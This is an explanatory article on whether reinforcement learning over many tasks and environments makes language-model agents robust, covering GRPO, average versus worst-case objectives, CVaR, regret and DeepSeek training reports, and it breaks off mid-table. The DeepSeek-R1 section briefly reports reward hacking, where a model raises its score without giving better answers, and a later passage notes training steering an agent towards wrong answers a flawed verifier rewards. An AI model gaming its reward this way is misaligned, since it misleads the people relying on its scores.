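# Does reinforcement learning across many tasks and environments make language models robust?

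## Training on many environments and two meanings of robustness

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, a scoring rule rates the outcome, and an algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models apply it after a model has learned from text, to improve its mathematics, programming and use of software tools. Several of them now run it over thousands of problems set in many different simulated software environments, and some credit this breadth with making the models robust. In its report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI calls a diverse set of training tasks crucial for robustness. "Robust" can mean that a model does well on average across many situations, which is what standard training optimizes for, or that it does acceptably in the worst of them.

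### The training loop

A travel-booking agent is a language model that looks up hotels, restaurants and trains through software tools and produces an itinerary. DeepSeek-AI gives an example of a training problem for such an agent. A user wants a three-day trip starting from Hangzhou that doesn't repeat any city, hotel, attraction or restaurant. The second day's budget depends on the price of the hotel. If the room costs 800 yuan or more, lunch and dinner together must cost less than 350 yuan, both restaurants must be rated at least 4.0, and the afternoon's attraction must cost less than 120 yuan. Finding a plan that meets every condition takes a long search, but a short program can check a proposed plan almost instantly.

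A task is the request together with the method for scoring the answer. The environment consists of the database, the tools and the rules for how they respond, and one environment can hold many tasks. The verifier is the program that does the checking.

In each training step, the algorithm draws a prompt and the model attempts it several times, with enough randomness that the attempts differ. The verifier gives each attempt a reward, in the simplest case 1 for success and 0 for failure. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less probable. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for this method. Earlier training on human feedback used a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people will prefer. RLVR keeps the same objective but replaces the reward model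 with a verification function.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-AI trained the model R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, or 512 scored attempts. DeepSeek-AI scored the attempts with simple rules, comparing mathematics answers with the known answer and running programs on a set of test cases. The model's success rate on AIME 2024, a set of American competition problems, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

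### GRPO and the average over prompts

Both DeepSeek models learned through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, traces to the earlier DeepSeekMath project. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second network to estimate how well an attempt should go. GRPO saves the memory for that network by comparing attempts at the same prompt with one another. If the model makes $G$ attempts and attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, the advantage of that attempt is

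$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose that 4 of 16 itineraries pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing itinerary gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. In simplified form, the algorithm then maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim P(Q)}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid q)}\, A_i\right]$$

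Here $q$ is a prompt, $o_i$ is an attempt, and the fraction compares the attempt's probability under the updated model with its probability under the model that produced it. The full formula also limits the size of each update and penalises drift from a reference model.

The expectation $\mathbb{E}_{q \sim P(Q)}$ at the front of the objective matters for robustness because it averages over prompts from the training mixture $P(Q)$. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) uses the same average in its plainer statement of RLVR, where the objective is expected reward over prompts and answers. Each prompt counts in proportion to how often it comes up. If 2% of the travel agent's prompts involve an airline with unusual refund rules, failing all of them lowers average success by at most two percentage points.

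GRPO does change how much individual prompts influence the model. When one itinerary in 16 passes, its advantage is about 3.9, but when eight pass, each of them gets 1.0. Rare successes on hard prompts therefore get more weight. DeepSeek-V3.2 uses a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which narrows the difference to 0.94 against 0.5. Both versions still average over prompts. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that when all attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt supplies no learning signal apart from the drift penalty. The model therefore learns nothing directly from an environment in which it always fails, even though that environment is surely a candidate for the worst one.

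### Four things that "diversity" can mean

A developer who wants broader training for the travel agent can broaden it in several ways, and they are easy to confuse.

Adding tasks means adding trips to book in the same booking system, with other dates, budgets and starting cities but the same tools and rules. Adding environments means using other booking systems, which may behave differently. One may hold a seat for ten minutes before payment, while another may need a separate call to confirm a cancellation or return an error instead of an empty list. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) formally define this distinction in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*. They define an environment as an executable set of rules that specifies its states, the available actions, how actions change the state, what the agent observes and what feedback it receives. A task adds a goal, constraints,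 starting conditions and a verifier without changing those rules. They also propose treating two environments as the same for training purposes if no agent from a chosen class would see any difference in its interactions with them, even if their code differs. By this test, a thousand booking sites with different names but identical behaviour would count as one environment.

Adding more harnesses means keeping the booking system the same while changing the instructions, tool format and memory handling in the software around the model. These changes can matter a good deal. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, keeps its earlier reasoning when tool results arrive but discards it when the user sends a new message. Some harnesses, including Roo Code and Terminus, deliver tool results as user messages, so the model may lose its reasoning partway through a job even though the task and the environment are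 unchanged. Zhang and colleagues would class some harness changes as new environments, because their definition of an environment includes the action interface. A separate term is still useful because a customer can change the harness without changing any booking rules.

Adding domains means adding other kinds of work, such as mathematics, programming or web search alongside travel. A model can be trained on many domains with little variety in other respects. For example, a mixture of ten domains may contain only one booking system.

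Surveys tend to favour variety in environments over variety in tasks alone. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection*, argue that diversity keeps agents from overfitting to particular patterns of action, and that environments deserve more emphasis than tasks. They also warn that adding more environments brings diminishing returns. The number of environments is also a poor measure of diversity, because "trained on 2,000 environments" may describe 2,000 different sets of rules or a few dozen with many variants. According to Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, researchers have well-established ways to check whether an environment works correctly, but have done much less work on measuring diversity.

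### Average case, worst case and distribution shift

Write $R_e(\theta)$ for the expected reward of a model with parameters $\theta$ in environment $e$, averaged over the tasks there. An average-case objective maximises expected reward over the training mixture:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}} p_{\text{train}}(e)\, R_e(\theta)$$

A worst-case objective maximises reward in the least favourable environment of a stated set $\mathcal{E}$:

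$$\max_\theta \min_{e \in \mathcal{E}} R_e(\theta)$$

The average-case and worst-case objectives can rank models differently. For example, two models might be tested on ten equally weighted booking systems. Model A succeeds 90% of the time on nine of them and 30% on the tenth, for an average of 84%. Model B succeeds 80% of the time on all ten. A is better on average, but B is better in the worst case. A company would want A if it could route the tenth system's customers to human staff, but otherwise it might well accept B's lower average.

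Distribution shift is any difference between the situations in training and those in use. With $x$ for a task:

$$p_{\text{use}}(e, x) \neq p_{\text{train}}(e, x)$$

Some shifts change only the proportions in which the environments occur. If half of all customers come to use the tenth booking system, with the rest spread over the other nine, model A's success rate falls to 60% while B's stays at 80%. A high worst-case success rate protects against every such change among the environments in $\mathcal{E}$. But if the shift brings in an eleventh system with rules that no training environment had, even a perfect solution to the worst-case problem doesn't guarantee success on that system, because the minimum is taken only over $\mathcal{E}$.

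Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) and conditional value at risk (CVaR) are intermediate objectives. Group DRO minimises the loss on whichever predefined group has the highest loss, and CVaR measures the average loss over the worst fraction of cases.

### What an average of 80.3 contains

Published scores for DeepSeek-V3.2 show the difference. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of the same name for customer-service agents. The agent talks with a simulated customer, follows a company policy and uses tools that read and change a database. The three domains are airline bookings, retail orders and telecom support. In telecom, the customer also has tools and must, for instance, switch off airplane mode when the agent asks. DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 80.3 overall, which is the unweighted mean of its three domain scores, allowing for rounding.

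| Domain | Tasks | DeepSeek-V3.2 score |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 50 | 63.8 |
| Retail | 115 | 81.1 |
| Telecom | 114 | 96.2 |

The best and worst domains are 32 points apart. The average also depends on the weighting. If every task counted equally instead of every domain, the same results would average about 84.2, because the airline domain has the fewest tasks. The airline score, which is the lowest, would still be 63.8, and an airline deploying the model would care about that score. DeepSeek-AI states that the benchmark's environments and tools did not appear in the model's reinforcement learning, so these are scores in held-out environments.

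The airline score, however, reflects faults in the benchmark as well as any weakness in the model. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), working at Amazon, audited the airline and retail tasks of the original τ-bench in *SABER*. They found contradictory booking policies in the airline tasks, and retail instructions that told the agent to charge "the credit card" of a customer with several. They estimated that such faults capped scores at roughly 70% in airline and 92% in retail. The faults carried over into τ²-bench. DeepSeek-V3.2 reached about 91% of the attainable score in airline and 88% in retail, so its apparent weakness in airline largely disappears. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page lists known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, has since corrected tasks in all three domains for its successor, *𝜏³-Bench*.

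The faults affect training as well as measurement. A worst-case objective concentrates on whichever environment has the lowest reward, which may be one with a broken verifier or impossible tasks. An average-case objective wastes effort on that environment only in proportion to its share of the mixture. Training for the worst case therefore requires cleaner environments than training for the average.

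The weakest environment also changes over time. Telecom, DeepSeek-V3.2's best domain, was hard when Barres and colleagues introduced it. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 34% of its tasks and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 49%. Sierra later added a banking domain in which the agent must find the relevant rules among 698 company documents. GPT-5.2, the best model when the domain was released, solved about 25% of the banking tasks, and about 40% even when given the right documents. Good scores in the three earlier customer-service domains were a poor guide to scores in banking, though banking is harder as well as unfamiliar.

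### Origins in robotics and video games

The hope that varied training will produce robustness is older than language-model agents. Tobin and colleagues described domain randomization in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017). They wanted a network trained on simulated images to locate objects on a real table, so they varied the textures, lights, camera position, number of distracting objects and visual noise from image to image. The reasoning, as *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (2020) summarises it, is that with enough variation in the simulator, the real world may look like one more variation.

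Domain randomization was an average-case method too. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) expresses it as an expected loss over the random variations. The paper also explains that the method encourages a network to ignore those variations when the correct answer does not depend on them. For example, changing the colour of a table does not change where a cup is. For a travel agent, the layout of a search result can be ignored in the same way, but a refund rule cannot, because a different rule calls for a different action. The agent has to notice which rules apply and adapt to them, which is harder to learn than ignoring a variation.

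*Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (2021) makes explicit a further assumption, that the real world has a non-zero probability under the training distribution. Roboticists had a particular target, so they could work towards this by trying a policy on the real robot and adjusting the variations used in training. The developer of a general language-model agent, by contrast, has to prepare for booking systems, company policies and harnesses that other people will write later.

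Research on video games provides evidence about how many training environments agents need. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) built Procgen, a suite of 16 video games whose levels a program generates at random. For each game, they trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels and tested them on unseen ones. Agents overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost all cases, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. In another experiment, agents trained on the same levels in the same order every time. They became competent at the early levels, but testing them on levels in a random order showed that they had learned almost nothing general about the game.

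These results are good evidence that variety improves generalisation to new levels of the same game. The unseen levels came from the same generator as the training levels, so the rules never changed. In the travel example, this is like booking new trips in a familiar system. Cobbe and colleagues also reported mean scores over levels, so an agent could close the gap between its mean scores on training and unseen levels and still fail consistently on some rare type of level.

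Language-model developers have applied the method to far more varied material and have mostly kept average reward as the objective. It is an open question whether breadth can substitute for a worst-case objective, that is, whether raising average reward over enough environments also raises reward in the least favourable one, even if the developer never thought to build it.

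## Theory: when a good average implies a good worst case

In theory, the policy with the best average across many environments also has the best worst case if the model can tell the environments apart and has the capacity to master all of them. When a model can't distinguish its environments, the policy with the best average may fail every time in a rare one. A good average then only loosely limits how badly the policy can do in any training environment, and it sets no limit for environments left out of the training mixture.

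### The three objectives in one form

Score each success as 1 and each failure as 0. Let $F_e(\theta) = 1 - R_e(\theta)$ be the failure rate in environment $e$, and let $p_e$ be that environment's share of the training mixture. The average-case objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_e p_e F_e(\theta)$$

For group DRO, treat each environment as a group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, show that minimising the worst group's failure rate is the same as minimising failure under the least favourable mixture of the groups:

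$$\min_\theta \max_e F_e(\theta) = \min_\theta \max_q \sum_e q_e F_e(\theta)$$

Here $q$ can be any set of weights that add up to 1. The two sides are equal because the most damaging choice of $q$ puts all the weight on the environment with the highest failure rate. CVaR has the same form but limits how far the weights can move from the training shares:

$$\min_\theta \max_{q_e \le p_e/\alpha} \sum_e q_e F_e(\theta)$$

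With $\alpha = 0.1$, no environment can count for more than ten times its training share, and the maximum equals the average failure rate over the worst tenth of the mixture. CVaR is the ordinary average when $\alpha = 1$ and group DRO when $\alpha$ is no larger than the smallest training share, so a developer can choose any point between the two. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) write the average and group DRO objectives in this way for language models in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*.

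The worst-case approach comes from control theory. The standard references, Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), study Markov decision processes, which are models of step-by-step decisions in which the current state and the chosen action set the probabilities of the next state. In the robust version, those probabilities are uncertain. Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) note in *EPOpt* that this field usually analyses the worst case directly, without assuming a distribution over environments. They add that most of its results concern linear systems or processes with finitely many states. Both are much simpler than a language model working in a booking system.

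### When the average and the worst case agree

If every prompt names the booking system, a policy can be treated as a separate plan for each system, and a model with enough capacity can use the best plan for each. That policy minimises both the average and the highest failure rate. If perfect success is possible on every system, the two objectives have the same solutions, because the average failure rate is zero only when every system's failure rate is zero.

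Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, make a similar point about different reward scalings. If the model is expressive enough and training finds the global optimum, maximizing any increasing function of the success rate puts all probability on correct responses. The choice of objective matters when training falls short of that optimum.

Suppose there is a system in which every policy sometimes fails. A policy that does as well as possible in every system is still optimal for both the average and the worst case. But the worst-case objective now has other solutions too, because it depends only on performance in the worst system. A model that fails 30% of the time in every system has the same worst case as one that fails 30% of the time in only one system.

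A good worst case on the training data also doesn't guarantee one on new data. Sagawa and colleagues trained image classifiers on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto water or land backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. After ordinary training to convergence, the classifier labelled every training image correctly. On new images it scored 97.3% on average, but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The perfect fit left group DRO with almost nothing to correct, because a model with no training errors is already optimal for both the average and the worst case. The results changed when the researchers added a strong penalty on large parameter values, which stopped the models from fitting the training data perfectly. They ran the same comparison on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which blond men were the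 rare group.

| Dataset and training | Worst group, average objective | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ordinary penalty | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| CelebA, ordinary penalty | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |

With the strong penalty, the models had to make trade-offs. Average-case training made them at the expense of the rare groups, and its accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group fell to 35.7% even on the training images. Group DRO kept that accuracy at 97.5%. On new images, group DRO's average accuracy was about a point higher than average-case training's for Waterbirds and 2.3 points lower for CelebA.

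These were supervised classifiers, so the numbers don't carry over to reinforcement learning, but the logic does. If a model already solves every training task in every environment, a worst-case objective can't improve it further, yet the model may still do badly on new tasks in an environment that supplied only a few training tasks. Even in the strongly penalised group DRO model, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest Waterbirds group and 1.0 for the largest.

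### A hidden environment: retry or check first

Optimizing the average and optimizing the worst case can produce different models for two reasons. The model's capacity may be limited, or its input may not show which environment it is in. Extra capacity doesn't help with the second problem.

Suppose the travel agent sends a booking request and the connection times out. The system has recorded the booking, but the agent can't see this, and neither the prompt nor the error message identifies the system. Blindly resending the request always succeeds on most systems, because they discard duplicates, but always fails on the rare ones that create a second booking. The agent could instead look up the customer's bookings first and resend only if the trip is missing. Assume that checking first succeeds 90% of the time on both kinds of system, because the extra steps sometimes exceed the time limit.

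If rare systems make up a share $\rho$ of the mixture, the average success rates are

$$\text{blind retrying: } 1-\rho \qquad\qquad \text{checking first: } 0.9$$

Blind retrying has the higher average as long as rare systems make up less than 10% of the mixture. Its worst-case score is 0% whatever their share, compared with 90% for checking first. At $\rho = 5\%$, training that fully maximized the average would therefore produce an agent that double-books every time it meets a rare system.

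The example also shows how breadth can help. If a developer adds environments until rare systems make up 11% of the mixture, checking first becomes the best policy on average too, and the highest failure rate drops from 100% to 10% even though the objective hasn't changed. The improvement comes from the mixture's composition, so going from ten systems to a thousand wouldn't change the best policy if rare systems made up 5% of the mixture in both cases.

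Better information can also make the same policy best for both the average and the worst case. If the agent could read the system's documentation before acting, it could retry in the common systems and check in the rare ones. Its average would be $1 - 0.1\rho$, higher than that of either simple policy, and its worst case would be as good as that of always checking.

### What GRPO's scaling does to the average

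GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives rare successes more weight and so might seem to push training towards the worst case. Davis and Recht derived the objective that GRPO optimises when it includes this division.

Let $p$ be the probability that the model succeeds on a given prompt. Without the division, the expected update follows the gradient of $p$. With a large number of attempts, the standard deviation of a pass-or-fail reward is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the scaled update follows

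$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\left(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\right)$$

GRPO with this scaling therefore maximises the arcsine of the square root of the success rate, averaged over prompts. This is exact in the idealised limit of many attempts per prompt and no small constant in the denominator.

This is still an average over prompts, and it gives extra weight to prompts with very high success rates as well as very low ones. An improvement of one percentage point counts about five times as much at a success rate of 1% or 99% as at 50%. A worst-case objective would put all its weight on the lowest success rate.

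In the booking example, the scaling favours the riskier policy. Blind retrying succeeds 100% of the time in common systems, and the arcsine rises steeply between 90% and 100%. The table applies Davis and Recht's formulas to the example, assuming that checking first succeeds 90% of the time on every task and that all attempts in a group run on the same system. It also includes rejection sampling, a simpler method that trains only on the successful attempts. Davis and Recht show that its objective is close to the logarithm of the success rate.

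| Objective | Share of rare systems above which checking first wins |
|---|---|
| GRPO with scaling, idealised limit | about 20% |
| GRPO with scaling, 16 attempts per prompt | about 14% |
| Average success rate | 10% |
| Rejection sampling, 16 attempts per prompt | about 3% |
| CVaR over the worst tenth of environments | 1% |
| Worst case | any share above zero |

The published formula in *DeepSeek-V3.2* omits the division. By the same derivation, its objective is therefore proportional to the plain average success rate, ignoring the limits on update size, the drift penalty and the adjustment for response length. In this example, omitting the division moves the result slightly closer to the one a worst-case objective would give.

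The table compares the best policies under each objective and doesn't predict which policy training will find. A model that always retries never succeeds in a rare system, so prompts from rare systems give it no learning signal under GRPO or rejection sampling. Training can reinforce checking only if some attempts already check first. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these scalings to the plain success rate, and they say the practical effect of a scaling is hard to guess when there are many prompts. But they show how to build an update that approximates any smooth scaling, so a developer could give more weight only to low success rates.

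### How much failure a good average allows

A developer who knows only the average failure rate $\bar F$ can still put a limit on failure in a single environment. Because $\bar F$ is a sum of non-negative terms, and one of them is $p_e F_e$,

$$F_e \le \frac{\bar F}{p_e}$$

With ten equally weighted environments and an average failure rate of 2%, no environment can have a failure rate above 20%. With 1,000 equally weighted environments, the formula gives a limit of 2,000%, which is useless because a failure rate can't exceed 100% anyway. The same 2% average could come from 20 environments in which the model always fails and 980 in which it never does. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 10% in every one of the 1,000, the average would have to be 0.01% or lower.

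So at a given average score, more breadth means a weaker guarantee for each environment. A high average on a broad suite can hide worse failures in individual environments than the same average on a narrow one, and only the separate scores would reveal them. Breadth is still useful, because average performance over 1,000 environments is better evidence about the whole range of situations than average performance over ten. The average does limit how common high failure rates can be. For example, with an average failure rate of 2%, environments with failure rates of 10% or more can make up at most a fifth of the mixture.

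A second limit concerns changes in how often each case occurs. Call each combination of environment and task a case $c$, with failure rate $F_c$ and training probability $p_c$. Suppose that use multiplies no case's probability by more than $1/\alpha$, so that the new probabilities satisfy $q_c \le p_c/\alpha$. Then

$$\sum_c q_c F_c \;\le\; \text{CVaR}_\alpha \;\le\; \frac{\bar F}{\alpha}$$

The first inequality holds because CVaR is the highest failure rate that any such change can produce. The second holds because the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases can't contribute more failures than all the cases together.

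Model A from the earlier example shows how different the two limits can be. It failed 10% of the time in nine booking systems and 70% of the time in the tenth, for an average failure rate of 16%. When half of all customers came to use the tenth system, that system's share rose fivefold, so $\alpha = 0.2$. The average implies only that the failure rate cannot exceed 80%. CVaR, taken over systems, averages the tenth system and one other with equal weight, which gives a limit of (70% + 10%)/2 = 40%, equal to the actual failure rate after the shift. The average may be enough when changes are small. If no case more than doubles in frequency, a 2% failure rate can rise to at most 4%.

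### Breadth and CVaR in simulated robots

Rajeswaran and colleagues tested the average and CVaR objectives on the same varied environments. They trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop forward, and varied its torso mass, the friction of the ground, and two properties of its joints. The policy received no information about these values, and its network had only two hidden layers of 64 units. Both limitations are reasons to expect the two objectives to produce different policies.

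In each training step, the EPOpt algorithm ran the policy once on each of 240 randomly varied robots. It learned from all 240 runs for the average objective, but only from the 10% with the lowest returns for the CVaR objective. The researchers then tested each policy across a grid of physical settings and compared it with a policy trained on a single robot with average physical settings.

| Training | Mean return | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
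|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed robot | 1710 | 414 | 352 |
| Varied robots, average objective | 3224 | 1354 | 1198 |
| Varied robots, CVaR over the worst tenth | 3063 | 2848 | 1618 |

Variation alone more than tripled the return at the 10th percentile. Changing the objective to train on the worst tenth then doubled it again, but lowered the mean by 5%. The gain at the 5th percentile was smaller. Training on the worst twentieth gave a lower mean and a lower 10th percentile than training on the worst tenth. This is about as direct a test of the question as the older literature offers, and in it variation gave a good part, but not all, of the benefit of a worst-case objective.

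Training on the worst tenth of runs from the start was also unstable, probably because the policy had too few good runs to learn from. The researchers solved this by using the average objective for the first 100 of 200 steps. The problem would be worse with pass-or-fail rewards, because whenever more than a tenth of all attempts fail, the worst tenth contains no successes to reinforce. A version for language models would have to rank environments by their average success and then learn from both successes and failures in the worst ones.

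An adversary can search for bad cases instead of relying on random sampling to find them. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained a second policy to push a simulated robot off balance. The two policies took turns learning, and the adversary's reward was the negative of the robot's. The maximum force available to the adversary played the role of $\alpha$, since a stronger adversary shifted training towards worse cases. On four walking, hopping and swimming tasks, with 50 training runs for each, the resulting policies had higher mean rewards than ordinary training even when no adversary was present at test time, so a worst-case objective doesn't always lower average performance. Pinto and colleagues also warn that very large forces make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the robot from succeeding.

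### Impossible environments and regret

If an adversary can choose any environment, the worst one is often one that no policy can solve. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this problem with two policies and two environments. The first policy scores 0 in both environments, while the second scores 100 in the first environment and −1 in the second, where the best possible score is 0. A worst-case objective selects the first policy, even though it never succeeds at anything, because its lowest score is one point higher.

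Their remedy is to minimise the largest regret. The regret of a policy in an environment is the gap between the best achievable reward there and the reward that the policy earns:

$$\text{Regret}_e(\theta) = \max_{\theta'} R_e(\theta') - R_e(\theta)$$

Regret is zero in an impossible environment, since no other policy would have done better. In the two-policy example, the useless policy has a regret of 100 and the useful one a regret of 1. Dennis and colleagues prove that minimising the largest regret selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that such a policy exists and that rewards clearly separate successes from failures.

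Nobody knows the best achievable reward in a newly generated environment, so their algorithm, PAIRED, estimates it with a second agent. A generator designs environments in which the second agent does well and the first does badly. They tested it on grid mazes, with ten trials for each of five training runs. In a hand-designed labyrinth that none of the agents had seen, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of trials. Agents trained against an ordinary worst-case adversary reached it in 10%, and agents trained on random obstacle layouts never did. In a harder maze, the success rates were 18%, 0% and 0%, respectively. There were many random layouts, but they almost never resembled mazes, so adding more would probably have helped very little.

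For language models, using regret would address the problem of impossible tasks discussed earlier, but not every broken verifier. If a verifier rewards a wrong answer that only the second agent has discovered, the regret looks large and training steers the first agent towards the same wrong answer.

Dennis and colleagues also give an example in which maximizing the average never selects the policy that succeeds in every environment, whatever the mixture. A score of 75 or more counts as success. A steady policy scores 75 in all five environments. Five other policies each score 100 in four environments and 0 in the fifth, and each fails in a different one. For any weights, the mean of the five risky policies' average scores is 80, so at least one of them beats the steady policy. In the booking example, by contrast, adding rare systems was enough to change the winner.

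The conflict depends on the gap between scores of 75 and 100. With a pass-or-fail verifier, the steady policy would score 1 everywhere, and no risky policy could beat its average. The simplest form of RLVR therefore avoids this conflict, but finer-grained rewards can bring it back. DeepSeek-V3.2's reward for reasoning and agent tasks includes a length penalty. If such a penalty applied to the extra lookup in the booking example, checking first would score lower in every system, and rare systems would need to make up a larger share of the mixture before checking first had the higher average.

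### Environments outside the training set

None of these limits applies to the eleventh booking system in the earlier example, because that system is outside the stated set. Two models can behave identically in every training environment but differently in the new system, so all three objectives give them the same score even if only one will work there. The limit on shifts doesn't help either, because the new system had zero probability in training, and any finite multiple of zero is still zero.

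A guarantee for the new system therefore also needs an assumption about how it resembles the old ones. Pinto and colleagues assumed that differences in friction or mass act like extra forces, so a robot trained to handle many forces would also handle those differences. Rajeswaran and colleagues tested something similar by keeping the torso mass fixed in training and varying only the other three properties. The policy worked across a broad range of torso masses, though a narrower one than when training had also varied the mass. This is encouraging for physical systems, where different causes can have similar effects, but it is much less clear what would make one company's refund rules resemble another's.

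The most common assumption is that new environments come from the same source as the old ones. Suppose that a program generates booking systems at random and a developer tests a finished model on 1,000 new ones. If the model never fails, the developer can be 95% confident that it would fail in fewer than 0.3% of the program's systems. This is strong evidence about typical systems but weak evidence about unusual ones. If one system in 10,000 has a peculiar refund rule, a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none of them. Training on the worst case in such a sample would miss the rule, as would training on the average.

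Guarantees based on the training data itself are harder to obtain, because the model may have fitted the particular tasks that it saw. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proved the first useful ones for RLVR on models with billions of parameters. For rewards between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{true mean} \ge \text{training mean} - \left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

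Here $m$ is the number of training prompts, $n$ is the number of attempts at each, and $C$ is the number of bits needed to describe everything that training changed in the model. The idea is that a very short description cannot store hundreds of thousands of answers, so a high score must reflect something more general than memorisation.

To make $C$ small, Zhu and colleagues trained a model in the usual way, then taught its skills to a copy of Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion parameters, in which only 3,984 numbers could change. They rounded each number to one of five values. The whole update was then less than 8,000 bits. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percentage points above the original model's accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the compressed model's measured accuracy. An ordinary compact method of fine-tuning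 the same model changed so many numbers that the formula gave no guarantee.

The guarantee covers mean reward on new prompts from the same distribution. It extends to work over several turns if the environment responds predictably or its randomness follows a fixed distribution. The paper excludes live tools whose behaviour changes over time. The authors also state that the bounds fail under a change of domain unless labelled data from the new domain are available.

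The guarantee also depends heavily on what counts as an independent draw. The mathematics model had 456,285 training prompts, and its allowance for error came to about 11 points. If a developer instead has half a million prompts set in 50 booking systems, the formula still gives a good guarantee for new trips in those systems. But it gives none for new systems from the same source, because only 50 systems were drawn independently. With an update as short as the mathematics model's, the developer would need about 270,000 independently drawn systems to bring the main error term down to ten points. This calculation is pessimistic, because models often generalise far better than such formulas can prove. Still, with a few thousand training environments, current theory provides no guarantee for new ones, even on average.

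Testing in the new domain requires far fewer tasks. If a developer has labelled tasks from that domain and used none of them in training, the allowance depends only on the number of test tasks, not on the size of the update. Zhu and colleagues used 4,096 tasks for each pair of their four domains, which gives an allowance of about 2.4 percentage points. After training on mathematics, the guaranteed accuracy in general knowledge was 25.9 points above the original model's accuracy, but after training on database queries, the guaranteed accuracy in mathematics was 4.0 points below the original model's.

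## Training reports: what DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen and others say they train on

How far a good average ensures good performance in any one environment depends on that environment's share of the training mixture and on what the developer left out. Developers publish part of this information in their models' technical reports. DeepSeek-AI gives the most detail. Four of its reports, from January 2025 to late 2026, show its training tasks changing from written exam questions to simulated office software and working copies of code repositories.

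### DeepSeek-R1: many tasks, little environment

DeepSeek-AI trained R1 in two stages of reinforcement learning, the first on reasoning problems and the second on a broader mixture. *DeepSeek-R1* lists the prompts:

| Kind of prompt | Number | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Match with a reference answer |
| Programming | 17,000 | Hidden test cases |
| Science | 22,000 | Match with the correct option |
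| Logic | 15,000 | Match with the correct option or number |
| General | 66,000 | Reward models |

The accompanying text adds 12,000 questions that test harmlessness and 8,000 bug-fixing problems from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The list may not describe the training data for R1-Zero, the earlier model that learned from reasoning problems alone. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, which DeepSeek-AI counts as 1.6 passes through the data. That implies a set of about 208,000 questions, more than twice the number of reasoning prompts in the list.

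Nearly all of these tasks have very little environment. A mathematics problem has no database, tools or state that an action could change. The model writes one answer and the verifier scores it. The mixture therefore covers many tasks and a fair range of domains, but the rules under which the model acts hardly vary.

The need for a reliable verifier also limited which tasks DeepSeek-AI included. It left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine, and it used only multiple-choice questions for science. General prompts had no such verifier, so DeepSeek-AI scored them with reward models. It included them only in the last 400 of the second stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training against reward models could lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without giving better answers.

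DeepSeek-AI credits the broader mixture with producing a model that reasons well and is also helpful and harmless. R1-Zero had limited ability in writing and open-ended questions, so this claim is about covering more domains, not handling unfamiliar tools or rules. Between the two stages, DeepSeek-AI also fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 worked examples. It warns that R1 may be limited in longer conversations because most of these examples were single exchanges. Both stages used the GRPO objective, which averages over prompts and has no worst-case term.

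### The 85,000 agent tasks of DeepSeek-V3.2

For V3.2, DeepSeek-AI added tasks in which the model acts through tools and sees the results. The table shows each kind's share, calculated from the task counts in *DeepSeek-V3.2*.

| Kind of agent task | Tasks | Share | Environment | Prompts |
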